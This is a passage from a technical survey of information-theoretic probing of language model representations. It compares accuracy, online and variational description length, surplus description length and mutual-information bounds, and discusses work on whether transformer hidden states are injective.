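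The control code also grows from layer to layer, which fits Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that word identity is harder to recover further from the input. The code for the real tags shrinks from 0.18 bits per label at layer 0 to 0.10 at layer 1, because layer 0 has no context to separate uses of a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb.

The variational code gives a second view of the same difference, since its training prunes the probe. Of the 1,024 inputs and the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, these numbers remained:

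| ELMo layer | Real tags | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

On layer 1, pruning reduced the probes from 2.07 million weights to about 40,000 for the real tags and about 307,000 for the random tags. It did not reduce accuracy, and the variational probes reached 97.7% on the real tags and 92.2% on the random ones.

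### What it means for accuracy to be wrong

Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy is wrong on layer 0 and that codelength is right. This assumes that a good measure should always rank real tags above random ones, which is a sensible requirement for a measure of how easily a probe can learn the label from the vectors, but not for a measure of how much information the vectors contain.

On layer 0, the vector identifies the word type, which determines the random control tag. H(Y | R) is therefore zero for the control task, and the mutual information is at its maximum, H(Y). The real tag of a word such as "love" also depends on the sentence, which layer 0 leaves out, so even a perfect probe would make mistakes. H(Y) is about the same for both tasks because their tag frequencies are similar. The layer 0 vectors therefore have more mutual information with the control tags than with the real ones,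 and the order of the two accuracies correctly reflects this.

With a fixed vocabulary, the control task would eventually have the shorter code too. Once the probe has learned the tag of every word, further random tags take almost no bits, while each real tag still takes H(Y | R) bits on average. Real text keeps introducing new words, so in practice the control task's code might never become the shorter one. But which task has the shorter code at 950,000 labels depends on the amount of text as well as on the vectors.

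The real tags have a shorter code on layer 1 (96 kbits) than on layer 2 (115 kbits), but Hewitt and Liang's linear probes had higher selectivity on layer 2 (31.4) than on layer 1 (26.0). Voita and Titov point out that nobody knows the true ranking of these layers in advance. A control task can test whether a measure separates real labels from random ones, but it cannot settle which measure to believe when two measures rank trained layers differently.

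### Probe settings and random seeds

Voita and Titov claim that codelength, unlike accuracy, doesn't require a search for the right probe settings. They repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 units. On layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. The other two had 50 units per hidden layer and were probably too small to memorise so many tags. With all ten probes, both codes were longer for the random tags than for the real ones.

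The order of the tasks was stable, but the codelengths themselves were not equally so. The ranges of the online code over the ten settings were:

| ELMo layer | Real tags (kbits) | Control task (kbits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
| 2 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

For the real tags, the choice of probe changes the codelength by about 10% at most. Layer 1's codelength is 19 to 24 kbits shorter than layer 2's in every setting, so layer 1 would still rank above layer 2 even if two researchers used different probes. The ranking of two representations only 5 kbits apart might change with the probe.

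The control codes vary much more. On layer 0, the random tags take between 1.7 and 2.7 times as many bits as the real ones, depending on the probe. The widest probes gave the shortest control codes. Although codelength is supposed to account for complexity, the online version depends on the learning algorithm and has no separate penalty for the complexity of the model, as Donoway and colleagues note. A probe with 50 units cannot store all the random tags, so they keep adding to the codelength in every block, however many examples the probe has seen.

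With the default probe, the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy depended on the random seed. One seed gave an accuracy of 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2, while another gave 97.38% and 97.48%. The codelengths of the layers stayed well apart with all five seeds.

This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the width or depth of the probe, at least for part of speech in ELMo. All ten probes were MLPs that used the same optimiser, initial learning rate and division into blocks, so the experiment leaves those choices untested.

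### Trained and untrained networks

In their second experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with an untrained version of it on seven tasks. The untrained version kept ELMo's layer 0 but replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices. The probe classifies a word in part-of-speech tagging and a phrase in constituent labelling. In coreference resolution, it decides whether two expressions, such as "the followers" and "they", refer to the same thing. Some of the results follow, with the trained network first in each cell.

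| Task and layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, layer 1 | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 |
| Constituents, layer 1 | 86.4 / 77.6 | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 |
| Coreference, layer 1 | 92.9 / 90.7 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 51 / 65 |
| Coreference, layer 2 | 92.2 / 90.4 | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |

The online code was shorter for the trained network in all fourteen comparisons (seven tasks on two layers). The variational code was shorter in all but one, coreference on layer 2, where the trained network's code was 2.5 kbits longer.

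A poor fit of the variational probe may explain the exception. On the trained layer 2, the variational probe reached only 90.3% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary probe, while on the untrained layer both reached about 90.4%. A probe that predicts worse needs more bits to encode the labels.

Accuracy was higher for the trained network than for the untrained one in all fourteen comparisons, so it ranked them correctly each time. The advantage of codelength is that it shows larger differences. On part of speech, the untrained network's accuracy is two points lower, while its online code is 53% longer.

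Even so, the untrained network scores well on this measure. The online code for part of speech takes 462 kbits on layer 0, which has no context. It takes 192 kbits on the trained layer 1 and 294 on the random one, so random mixing of neighbouring words accounts for 168 of the 270 kbits that the trained layer saves. Voita and Titov write that the gain from context is at most half as large for the untrained network. This holds for the online compression ratios on layer 1, but not for all the variational ones. For part of speech, the variational ratio rises from 23.4 on layer 0 to 54.0 with the trained network and 41.4 with the untrained one, so the untrained network's gain is more than half the trained network's.

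The pruned probes hardly differ between the trained and untrained networks. For part of speech on layer 1, the trained network's probe kept 878 inputs and hidden layers of 42 and 172 units, while the untrained network's probe kept 876 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 228 units. Probe size separated real tags from random tags much more clearly than it did the trained network from the untrained one.

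### Rankings that change with the amount of data

Whitney and colleagues object that codelength can rank the same representations differently when the dataset grows. Suppose that n labels take 100 + 0.30n bits with representation A and 1,000 + 0.10n bits with representation B. Probes learn from A almost at once but keep needing 0.30 bits per label, while B takes longer to learn and then needs only 0.10. The codes have equal length when

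100 + 0.30n = 1,000 + 0.10n

which gives n = 4,500. For 1,000 labels, A has the shorter code, with 400 bits against 1,100. For 10,000 labels, B has the shorter code, with 2,000 bits against 3,100.

Whitney and colleagues found such a reversal in ELMo, using Voita and Titov's code, part-of-speech task and probe. The loss in the table is the average cross-entropy on new labels.

| ELMo layer | Loss, n = 461 | Codelength, n = 461 | Loss, n = 474,838 | Codelength, n = 474,838 |
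|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 885 | 0.17 | 92,403 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1,009 | 0.08 | 52,649 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1,018 | 0.09 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 has the shortest code for 461 labels and by far the longest for 474,838. The representation with the shortest code also changed with the number of labels on MNIST, a dataset of pictures of handwritten digits. With 60 labels, it was an autoencoder's summary of each picture in eight numbers. With 31,936 labels, it was the last hidden layer of a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which had a codelength of 2,165, compared with 4,898 for the autoencoder.

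Both codelengths are correct despite the objection. For a researcher who will only ever have 461 labels, the table shows that layer 0 allows the shortest message. It does not show that layer 0 encodes part of speech best, because none of the three probes predicts the tags well after 461 examples. Codelengths always give a ranking, even when no probe has yet learned the task.

### Surplus description length and sample complexity

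Whitney and colleagues therefore fix the quality of the probe in advance and measure what it takes to get there. Let L(m) be the expected loss on new examples of a probe trained on m labels, and let ε be the loss at which the researcher counts the task as solved. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of labels with which the probe reaches this loss:

sample complexity = min {m : L(m) ≤ ε}

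The surplus description length also takes into account how far the probe was from the target along the way:

surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(m) − ε)

Surplus description length sums the probe's loss above a target ε over all training-set sizes m, without an upper limit. On a plot of the learning curve, it is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at ε. Ordinary codelength is the whole area under the curve, up to the dataset size n. Once the probe's loss reaches ε, more data no longer changes the surplus.

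In the example, suppose that with A, the first 50 labels take 2.3 bits each and later ones take 0.30, and that with B, the first 400 labels take 2.6 bits each and later ones take 0.10. These numbers give the two codelengths above when n is at least 400.

| Target loss ε | A: labels needed | A: surplus bits | B: labels needed | B: surplus bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50 | 100 | 400 | 920 |
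| 0.10 | never reached | infinite | 400 | 1,000 |

A is better by both measures with the easier target, and B is better by both with the harder one. The ranking no longer depends on n, but it does depend on ε.

Estimating an infinite sum requires some assumption, and Whitney and colleagues assume that more data never makes a probe worse on average. This lets them stop at the first training-set size where the loss falls to ε. They train probes at 10 to 20 sizes and treat the loss as constant between them, as the online code does within its blocks. If the loss is still above ε when the data run out, they report the sum so far as a lower bound.

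For ELMo, ε was 0.1. With 461 labels, the measures gave only lower bounds for all three layers, so the layers could not be ranked. With 474,838 labels, the surplus was 2,765 for layer 1, 7,070 for layer 2, and more than 40,883 for layer 0. Layer 1 reached the target loss at 237,967 labels and layer 2 at 474,838. These are the first sizes tested at which the loss was low enough, so the true sample complexities may be smaller.

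Even a large dataset is not always enough to rank representations. On the digits, the raw pixels reached the target at 31,936 labels, with a surplus description length of 1,837. The autoencoder had not reached the target, so its surplus description length has only a lower bound of 1,705 and could end up above or below the pixels' 1,837.

The choice of ε matters as much as the choice of n did, but the researcher has to state ε explicitly. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its loss as ε, which guarantees that the target is attainable. For practical systems, they suggest taking ε from the system's specification. For example, a company that needs 80% accuracy and pays for every label wants the representation that reaches 80% with the fewest labels. If ε is below the lowest loss that any probe can reach, both measures are infinite for every representation.

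Both measures still depend on the probe. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the probe's architecture and other settings, and suggest combining several probes as a remedy.

### Priors and the variational code

The variational code also depends on the prior that Alice and Bob agree on. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 3.3 bits to encode under the prior N(0, 1), but about 290 bits under N(0, 0.05²), which makes such a large weight extremely unlikely. A weight with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.01 instead takes more bits under the wide prior (5.9) than under the narrow one (2.4). Training reduces the effect because it favors weights that take few bits to encode under the prior in use.

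Blier and Ollivier used the narrow prior for image classifiers and chose its width to give the shortest codes, but the results were still poor. The digit labels take 199 kbits with the uniform code, 24.1 with the best variational code and 4.10 with the best online code. The CIFAR-10 labels take 166, 89.0 and 45.3 kbits, respectively. On new CIFAR-10 photographs, the network that gave the best variational code was only 61.6% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the network that gave the best online code.

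They doubted that the prior was the cause, since Gaussian priors of other widths gave similar results. They considered three other explanations without settling on one: imperfect training, an approximation too simple to match the true Bayesian posterior, and the possibility that even the exact Bayesian code would be longer than the online code.

The two codes were much closer in length in Voita and Titov's experiments. In the comparison of real and random tags, the default probe's online code was 6 to 17% longer than its variational code. They suggest that the particular variational method caused the earlier failure. That may be right, since they used the pruning prior of Louizos and colleagues instead of a Gaussian. But they also had an easier problem, because a probe starts from the features of a trained network, while an image classifier has to learn its features from pixels. Neither paper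 tried both priors on the same task, so their results do not separate the two explanations.

### Blocks and probe families

The online code needs no prior over weights, but its length depends on how often Alice and Bob retrain. Blier and Ollivier cite a classical result for models with d parameters that meet strong assumptions, among them that the data really come from the model. The codelength is then about

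n H(Y | R) + (d/2) log₂ n

Each doubling of the data thus adds d/2 bits for learning the model. The same formula implies that using a probe trained on m labels wastes about 0.72d/m bits on the next label. If Alice and Bob retrain only when the data have doubled, they encode the next m labels with this probe and waste 0.72d bits, 44% more than the d/2 bits with constant retraining. If they wait until the data have quadrupled, they waste 2.16d bits, compared with d bits under constant retraining.

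Neural networks do not meet the assumptions, so the percentages are only a guide. But a coarse schedule always adds the most to the codelength of representations that take long to learn. In the earlier example, adding 44% to the fixed part of the codelength for both A and B would move the crossing point from 4,500 labels to 6,480. Two codelengths are therefore comparable only if they come from the same schedule.

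The first blocks are a particular problem in small datasets. The smallest of Voita and Titov's seven tasks, classifying how two marked words are related, has 6,851 training examples and 19 possible labels. Their first block is 0.1% of the data, so the first probe learned from about seven examples. On layer 0, the online code for this task was 38% longer than the variational code (15.9 kbits against 11.5), the largest gap between the two codes in that experiment. Overfitting in the early blocks is a likely reason.

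Blier and Ollivier reduce such early losses by switching between models during the transmission, which shortened their CIFAR-10 code from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits. Telling Bob which model to use takes very few bits. Using a single network and choosing only how long to train it gave almost the same result, 34.9 kbits, so nearly a quarter of the original codelength came from using one fixed training procedure at every dataset size.

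*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* compares representations by the length of a code that can switch between probes as the number of examples grows. A simple probe may predict best after a hundred examples and a complicated one after a hundred thousand, so a code that switches at the right points uses the best probe at each stage. The researcher no longer has to pick one probe, but still has to decide which probes the code can switch between.

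### Recent uses and a test of stability

Researchers often choose description length because they expect it to be more robust than accuracy. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), for example, uses the online code on the grounds that ordinary probe results depend heavily on hyperparameters. But studies differ in how they compute the code.

*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (Astrach and Pinter, 2025) studied small transformers that turn a word such as "hug" into an inflected form such as "hugged". The networks read and write phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. For each of seven languages, probes with two hidden layers of 100 units predicted features of a phoneme, such as whether it is voiced, from the network's vector for that phoneme. Each feature had three possible values.

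When Astrach and Pinter shuffled the labels, every compression score fell below 1.0, meaning the online code was longer than the uniform code, as one would expect for labels without any regularity. With the real labels, the vectors of single sounds scored highest on sound length in Hungarian, where nearly every sound has a long and a short version. Vowel harmony, a rule that makes the vowels of a word share a feature, compressed well only when the probe used vectors that depend on the whole word.

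The scores are harder to interpret as codelengths. A language has few phonemes, so Astrach and Pinter trained each network with several seeds to get more vectors, then oversampled the data by a factor of three. Bob may already have an exact copy of a vector and its label, which shortens the message whether or not a general rule relates vectors to labels. They also gave rare labels more weight in the loss, and if the reported sum includes those weights, it is not the length of any message.

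*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to a model that forecasts time series. Its probe continues training on each new block, mixed with a sample of the old data, instead of starting again. This saves memory but changes the learning algorithm and therefore the code. As a check, the probe should fail to compress random labels.

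Sun and colleagues evaluated word-contribution scores on five language models and four datasets, giving the probe the five highest scores in each text. When the text contradicted the model's memory, the scores from removing one word at a time typically reduced uncertainty about whether the model had relied on the text or its memory by about 20%. A method based on a single selected attention head reduced it by about 16.5%, and two widely used methods by only about 9%. These percentages come from mutual information, and the codelengths followed the same trends.

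Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied stability on a larger scale in *PolyPythias*. They trained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. The seed determined the initial weights and the order of the training text. At many points during training, they fitted linear probes with a variational code for seven tasks, including part of speech, coreference and sentiment. They divided each codelength by the codelength for the same network before training, so a lower ratio means training made the labels easier to predict.

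The ratio began to fall after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and settled after about 10,000. Its final value was similar across model sizes for grammatical tasks. For tasks that depend more on meaning, it was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the models with more than 100 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues found that these patterns were largely the same across seeds.

This is much broader evidence than five seeds on ELMo, but it concerns a different source of variation. Voita and Titov changed the probe's seed and kept the language model fixed, whereas van der Wal and colleagues retrained the language model and kept the probe family and the type of prior fixed. The ratio was similar across the retrained models, so a codelength from one training run is likely to hold for another run of the same model. These results don't show how much the ratio would change with a different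 prior, a nonlinear probe or the online code.

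## Mutual information between a representation and a label

A codelength depends on the number of labels and on how quickly a probe learns. To avoid both dependencies, Pimentel and colleagues propose that probing should estimate I(Y; R), the mutual information between the label and the representation. They assume a true distribution over sentences, word positions and labels, and treat the annotated corpus as a sample from it. Under this distribution, I(Y; R) has a fixed value that does not depend on the probe. The entropy of the labels, H(Y), is the same for every representation, so two representations can differ in mutual information only through H(Y | R), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the representation is known.

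### A lower bound from the probe's loss

A researcher can measure only a probe's cross-entropy, which exceeds H(Y | R) by the expected KL divergence. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(Y) therefore gives

H(Y) − H_q(Y | R) = I(Y; R) − E[KL(p(· | r) ‖ q(· | r))]

A KL divergence is never negative, so

I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | R)

The label's entropy minus the probe's cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information. The gap is the expected KL divergence between the label's true conditional distribution given the representation and the probe's predicted distribution.

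In the earlier example of "love", the representation indicates the right label 90% of the time and has 0.531 bits of mutual information with the label. The following probes all predict the label that the representation indicates, so each is 90% accurate. They differ only in the probability they give that label.

| Probability of the chosen label | Cross-entropy (bits) | Lower bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
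| 80% | 0.522 | 0.478 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.677 | 0.323 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The cautious probe in the top row gives a lower bound of 0.478 bits instead of 0.531, and the most confident one gives a bound near zero. An even more confident probe would give a negative bound, which is valid but uninformative. These figures use exact averages. With a finite test set, both H(Y) and the cross-entropy are estimates, so their difference can exceed the true mutual information by chance.

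*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) used this bound to study grammatical properties such as tense and number in 36 languages. The probe for Latin had an average accuracy of slightly over 65%, but the estimated mutual information was close to zero because always guessing the most common value of each property also gives 65%. If a property has two values with frequencies of 65% and 35%, its entropy is 0.934 bits. A probe that has learned only these frequencies also has a cross-entropy of 0.934 bits, so the bound is zero bits.

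### The case for the best-performing probe

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the label, so the highest bound is the closest to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the probe with the lowest cross-entropy, however complicated it is. For each estimate in their experiments, they trained 50 MLPs with different settings, kept the one that did best on a validation set, and computed the bound on a separate test set. The best probe isn't always the largest, because a large probe that overfits has a high cross-entropy on new text.

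This contradicts the advice drawn from control tasks. Hewitt and Liang had distinguished between a probe that reveals structure in the representation and one that has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. Learning the task means learning p(y | r), and the better the probe learns it, the closer the bound is to the mutual information. On this view, the MLP that did well on random tags also found information that was in ELMo's vectors, since they identify the word.

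### The criticism of control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs a baseline but object to how control tasks provide one. A control task gives each word type a single tag, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on the sentence. The tags are also random, so the task hardly resembles natural language. A lookup table that gives unknown words the most frequent tag solves it without any trained weights. If 3% of the test words are new and the most frequent tag is correct for 14% of them, the table is right 97.4% of the time.

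They also question why a probe should be bad at memorising. Speakers of a language generalise, but they also memorise a great deal, especially vocabulary. Choosing probes for high selectivity disfavours those that can memorise.

Hewitt and Liang gave two examples in which an unselective probe seemed misleading. Their MLP often tagged words ending in -s as plural proper nouns. It also found no advantage for ELMo's second layer over a baseline without context, although a linear probe did. Pimentel and colleagues interpret both examples in the MLP's favor. They argue that the MLP was more accurate overall, so it misread the representation less often than the linear probe. And if a linear probe finds a difference between two representations that a stronger probe does not, both may contain the same information, which is just easier to extract from one of them.

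These objections are right if the aim is to measure how much information a vector contains. But a control task is deliberately trivial, because it is meant to test how well the probe can memorise.

### Zhu and Rudzicz's reply

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between an informative representation and a probe that has learned the task. They rearrange the same equation to show what a probe's loss consists of:

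H_q(Y | R) = H(Y) − I(Y; R) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

The label entropy H(Y) is fixed, so a probe's cross-entropy loss can be low because the mutual information between the representation and the label is high, or because the KL divergence between the true label distribution and the probe's predictions is low. "An Information Theoretic View on Selecting Linguistic Probes" links high mutual information to a rich representation and low KL divergence to a probe that has learned the task.

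For example, a perfect probe on the noisy representation of "love" has a loss of 0.469 bits. The other representation from the earlier example is blank in 20% of cases and has 0.8 bits of mutual information with the label. A probe on it has the same loss if it gives the correct label a probability of only 79.2% in the clear cases and 50% on the blanks. The second representation has 0.269 bits more information about the label, but its probe's poor fit adds the same amount to the loss.

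Zhu and Rudzicz are right that a difference in loss between two representations can be due to the probes, so a ranking based on loss can be wrong. But the KL term can only raise the loss, so the loss still sets a minimum for the mutual information, and a low loss guarantees that it is high, as Pimentel and colleagues maintain. For a single representation, H(Y) and I(Y; R) are both constant, so the probe with the lowest loss also has the lowest KL divergence.

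Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks are equivalent to the alternative that Pimentel and colleagues proposed, a control function, which removes something such as context from the representation and leaves the labels alone. Write C for the control label and B for the baseline representation that the control function produces. If selectivity uses cross-entropy instead of accuracy, it is

H_q(C | R) − H_q(Y | R) = constant + KL_C − KL_R

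where KL_C and KL_R are the probe's expected KL divergences on the control task and the real task. The constant contains entropies and mutual information, which do not depend on the probe. For the control function,

H_q(Y | B) − H_q(Y | R) = constant + KL_B − KL_R

where KL_B is the divergence of a probe that predicts the real labels from the baseline. The two criteria therefore differ only through KL_C and KL_B. If C is independent of R, and B is independent of Y, the best that either probe can do is to learn how frequent the labels are. The remaining difference then depends only on the randomisation and the label frequencies, which Zhu and Rudzicz regard as irrelevant.

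However, the labels in Hewitt and Liang's control task are not independent of the representation. If the vector identifies the word, H(C | R) is zero. The probe's entire loss on the control task is then KL_C, which reflects its failure to memorise the labels and varies widely with probe size. So the proof covers only fully random controls, not the control tasks that researchers use.

The experiment does not make up for this. Zhu and Rudzicz trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 settings, in English, French and Spanish, and ranked them by both criteria. The rank correlations between selectivity in accuracy and the control-function criterion in cross-entropy were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. They call this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion have similar correlations,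 but those are also below 0.18, so a more natural reading is that none of the rankings agree much. They also found that both criteria favoured smaller probes in general and a small penalty on large weights, whereas the lower bound on mutual information favours whichever probe predicts best.

### A representation holds as much information as its sentence

The proposal to measure mutual information has a consequence that Pimentel and colleagues themselves call cynical. Let S be the sentence together with the position of the word whose label is in question. Under three premises, I(Y; R) = I(Y; S), so the representation contains exactly as much information about the label as the text that went into the network. The premises are:

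- The network is deterministic, so R = f(S) for some function f.
- No two inputs share a vector, so f has an inverse that recovers S from R.
- The reader of the vector is unbounded and can use any function of it, however complicated.

The proof applies the data-processing inequality twice. R is a function of S, so

I(Y; S) ≥ I(Y; R)

But S is also a function of R, namely f⁻¹(R), so

I(Y; R) ≥ I(Y; f⁻¹(R)) = I(Y; S)

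The two quantities must therefore be equal.

The proof corresponds to tagging a word by looking up its vector in a table of all sentences and their vectors, then giving the matching sentence to the best possible tagger. This does not require the network to have learned any grammar. Random serial numbers, one for each sentence and position, would have the same mutual information with the tags. If the sentence determines the tag, then H(Y | S) = 0, and every representation that meets the premises has the maximum mutual information, H(Y).

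The theorem applies to every layer that keeps inputs distinct, whether or not the network has been trained. It does not apply to ELMo's layer 0, which has no context. Hewitt and Liang had similarly remarked that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless representation.

The premise that the network is deterministic is the least controversial. After training, a network with fixed weights computes the same vector for the same sentence every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines. If someone adds noise to the vectors, I(Y; S) ≥ I(Y; R) still holds, but it may no longer be possible to recover the sentence from its vector, and the representation can have less information about the label than the text does.

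### Whether two inputs can share a vector

Pimentel and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that every vector is unique. There are countably many sentences but uncountably many real vectors, and the probability of drawing the same vector twice from a normal distribution is zero. But a network doesn't draw its vectors at random, and many of its operations map different inputs to the same output. Layer normalisation, for example, gives the same output for a vector and for twice that vector, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the formula.

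Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, supply a proof for decoder-only transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, which reads text from left to right. They show that different prompts almost surely have different vectors at the last token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The argument has four steps:

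1. They fix two different prompts and take the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the network's weights. The usual building blocks of a transformer make this function real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper. To exclude the former, they construct weights for which the two vectors differ. If the prompts differ at an early token, for instance, one attention head can copy that token to the last position.
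3. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the weights for which any pair collides also have measure zero. Random initial weights fall into this set with probability zero.
4. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with positive volume into a set of measure zero. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

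The theorem does not establish the premise for BERT, whose vectors depend on words on both sides. In a decoder, as Nikolaou and colleagues point out, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The word "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "love your neighbour", but a decoder computes the same vector for it in both. A single vector thus contains as much information about the label as the text up to and including that word, which can be less than the whole sentence contains. Only the last vector, or all the vectors together, identifies the full text.

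Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions. The smallest distance in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision.

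### Finite precision

The proof treats weights and vectors as real numbers, but computers round them. Pimentel and colleagues set this aside in a footnote. Rounding makes the premise false for long enough texts. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more sequences of 3,900 tokens than there are vectors, and some sequences must share a vector.

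Almost all of these sequences are gibberish that nobody will ever write, so the count is weak evidence about ordinary text. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families on prompts from film reviews and web pages. It found no exact collisions at the usual 16-bit precision, or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits per number. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues also tested 4-bit precision and found no collisions, but they rounded the weights, which leaves the vectors themselves at a higher precision.

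von Strauss also notes that the guarantee for training does not cover low-precision updates or the common practice of clipping large gradients. The experiments are therefore better evidence about real models than the theorem is.

Unusual texts can come much closer to a collision. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if the influence of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision after about 50 repetitions of a digit. The vectors also converged with varied digits, but later. Rare tokens can also cause near-collisions. *TIDE* (2026) reports that in a Llama model with a billion parameters, the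 vectors of sentences that differ in one poorly trained token stay close together through almost all layers.

The damage to mutual information is nevertheless small if collisions are rare. A vector with a single possible source loses nothing, and a vector with several loses at most log₂ K bits about the label. If a fraction ε of the words in a corpus have a vector that some other input shares, then

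I(Y; S) − I(Y; R) ≤ ε log₂ K

With 45 tags and collisions on one word in a thousand, the representation has at most 0.0055 bits less mutual information with the tag than the sentence has. The two amounts are therefore approximately equal for ordinary text, though not exactly equal on a computer.

### The unbounded reader

Distinct vectors guarantee that an inverse exists, but not that anyone can find it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if someone can find an inverse in practice.

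Nikolaou and colleagues found an algorithm that recovers a decoder's prompt from its vectors. It starts at the first position and tries tokens until one produces the vector there, then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the vectors of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. However, it needs the vectors at every position and a copy of the network, while a probe usually gets a single vector and no copy. In principle the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that vector to future work.

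A reader who has recovered the sentence must also know how to tag it. Mutual information is defined by the true distribution p(y | r), but a probe has to learn that distribution from examples. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) return to the equal-information result and identify this as its weakness. They write that with unlimited data and computation, there would be no point in using a pretrained network.

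They replace the ideal reader with one who starts from a prior over a probe's weights and has seen m labelled examples. Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, is the difference between two cross-entropies:

I_m(R → Y) = H_m(Y) − H_m(Y | R)

H_m(Y) is the probe's average loss on new labels without the representation, and H_m(Y | R) is its loss with the representation. Processing the representation can increase the difference, H_m(Y) − H_m(Y | R), because the probe may learn faster from the processed vector. The difference can also be negative. In experiments on part of speech and grammatical relations between words, BERT's large vectors made predictions worse when there were very few examples, because the probe overfitted. As m grows, the difference approaches the true mutual information under standard conditions, provided the probe family contains the true distribution.

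This brings the measure close to the online code. If Alice and Bob update such a Bayesian probe after every label, the sum of I_m over m = 0, …, n − 1 is the expected number of bits that the representation saves them. Pimentel and Cotterell plot I_m as a curve instead of summing it, so a researcher can see whether one representation is better with little data and another with more.

The same problem arises for experiments that intervene on a network. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and look for a map between its variables and parts of the network's hidden state. They then swap one of these parts between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. The main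 assumptions are that different inputs have different hidden states, as before, and that every output can be reached from each layer.

They tested this on a task in which a language model must work out who received something in a short story about two people. Under a complicated non-linear map, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters agreed almost perfectly with the proposed algorithm throughout training, and even before training, when it could not do the task. A linear map came close only once the model was fully trained. But the non-linear maps did not work well for names absent from their training data, so the ability to generalise still separates a memorised map from an informative one. Sutter and colleagues, who include Pimentel, write that the literature on probes never resolved how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

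### What is left for mutual information to measure

Suppose that two representations R₁ and R₂ both meet the premises, such as two layers of BERT, or a trained and an untrained network. Their mutual information with the label is then the same. A researcher who estimates it with probes q₁ and q₂ will still usually get two different numbers, and the difference between the estimates is

[H(Y) − H_q₁(Y | R₁)] − [H(Y) − H_q₂(Y | R₂)] = E[KL₂] − E[KL₁]

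The difference between the two estimates comes entirely from how well the probes fit. If the estimate for the trained network is higher, that is because its vectors made p(y | r) easier to learn, not because they contained more information. Better probes bring both estimates closer to I(Y; S), so following the advice to use the best possible probe eventually removes the difference the researcher set out to measure.

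With perfect probes, the result would therefore describe the language rather than the network. I(Y; S) is the information a sentence provides about the part of speech of one of its words. Comparing it with the information in the word alone shows how much context matters for tagging in a language such as English or Finnish. The result would be the same for any network that keeps its inputs distinct.

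Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and ask whether probing for the amount of information makes sense. They suggest that researchers should instead define what it means for information to be easy for a probe to extract, since a later layer or another program can benefit from a convenient arrangement of the information even when the arrangement adds none. They do not attempt a definition in that paper, but they name one candidate, the information that a predictor from a fixed family can use.

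## Information that a limited predictor can use

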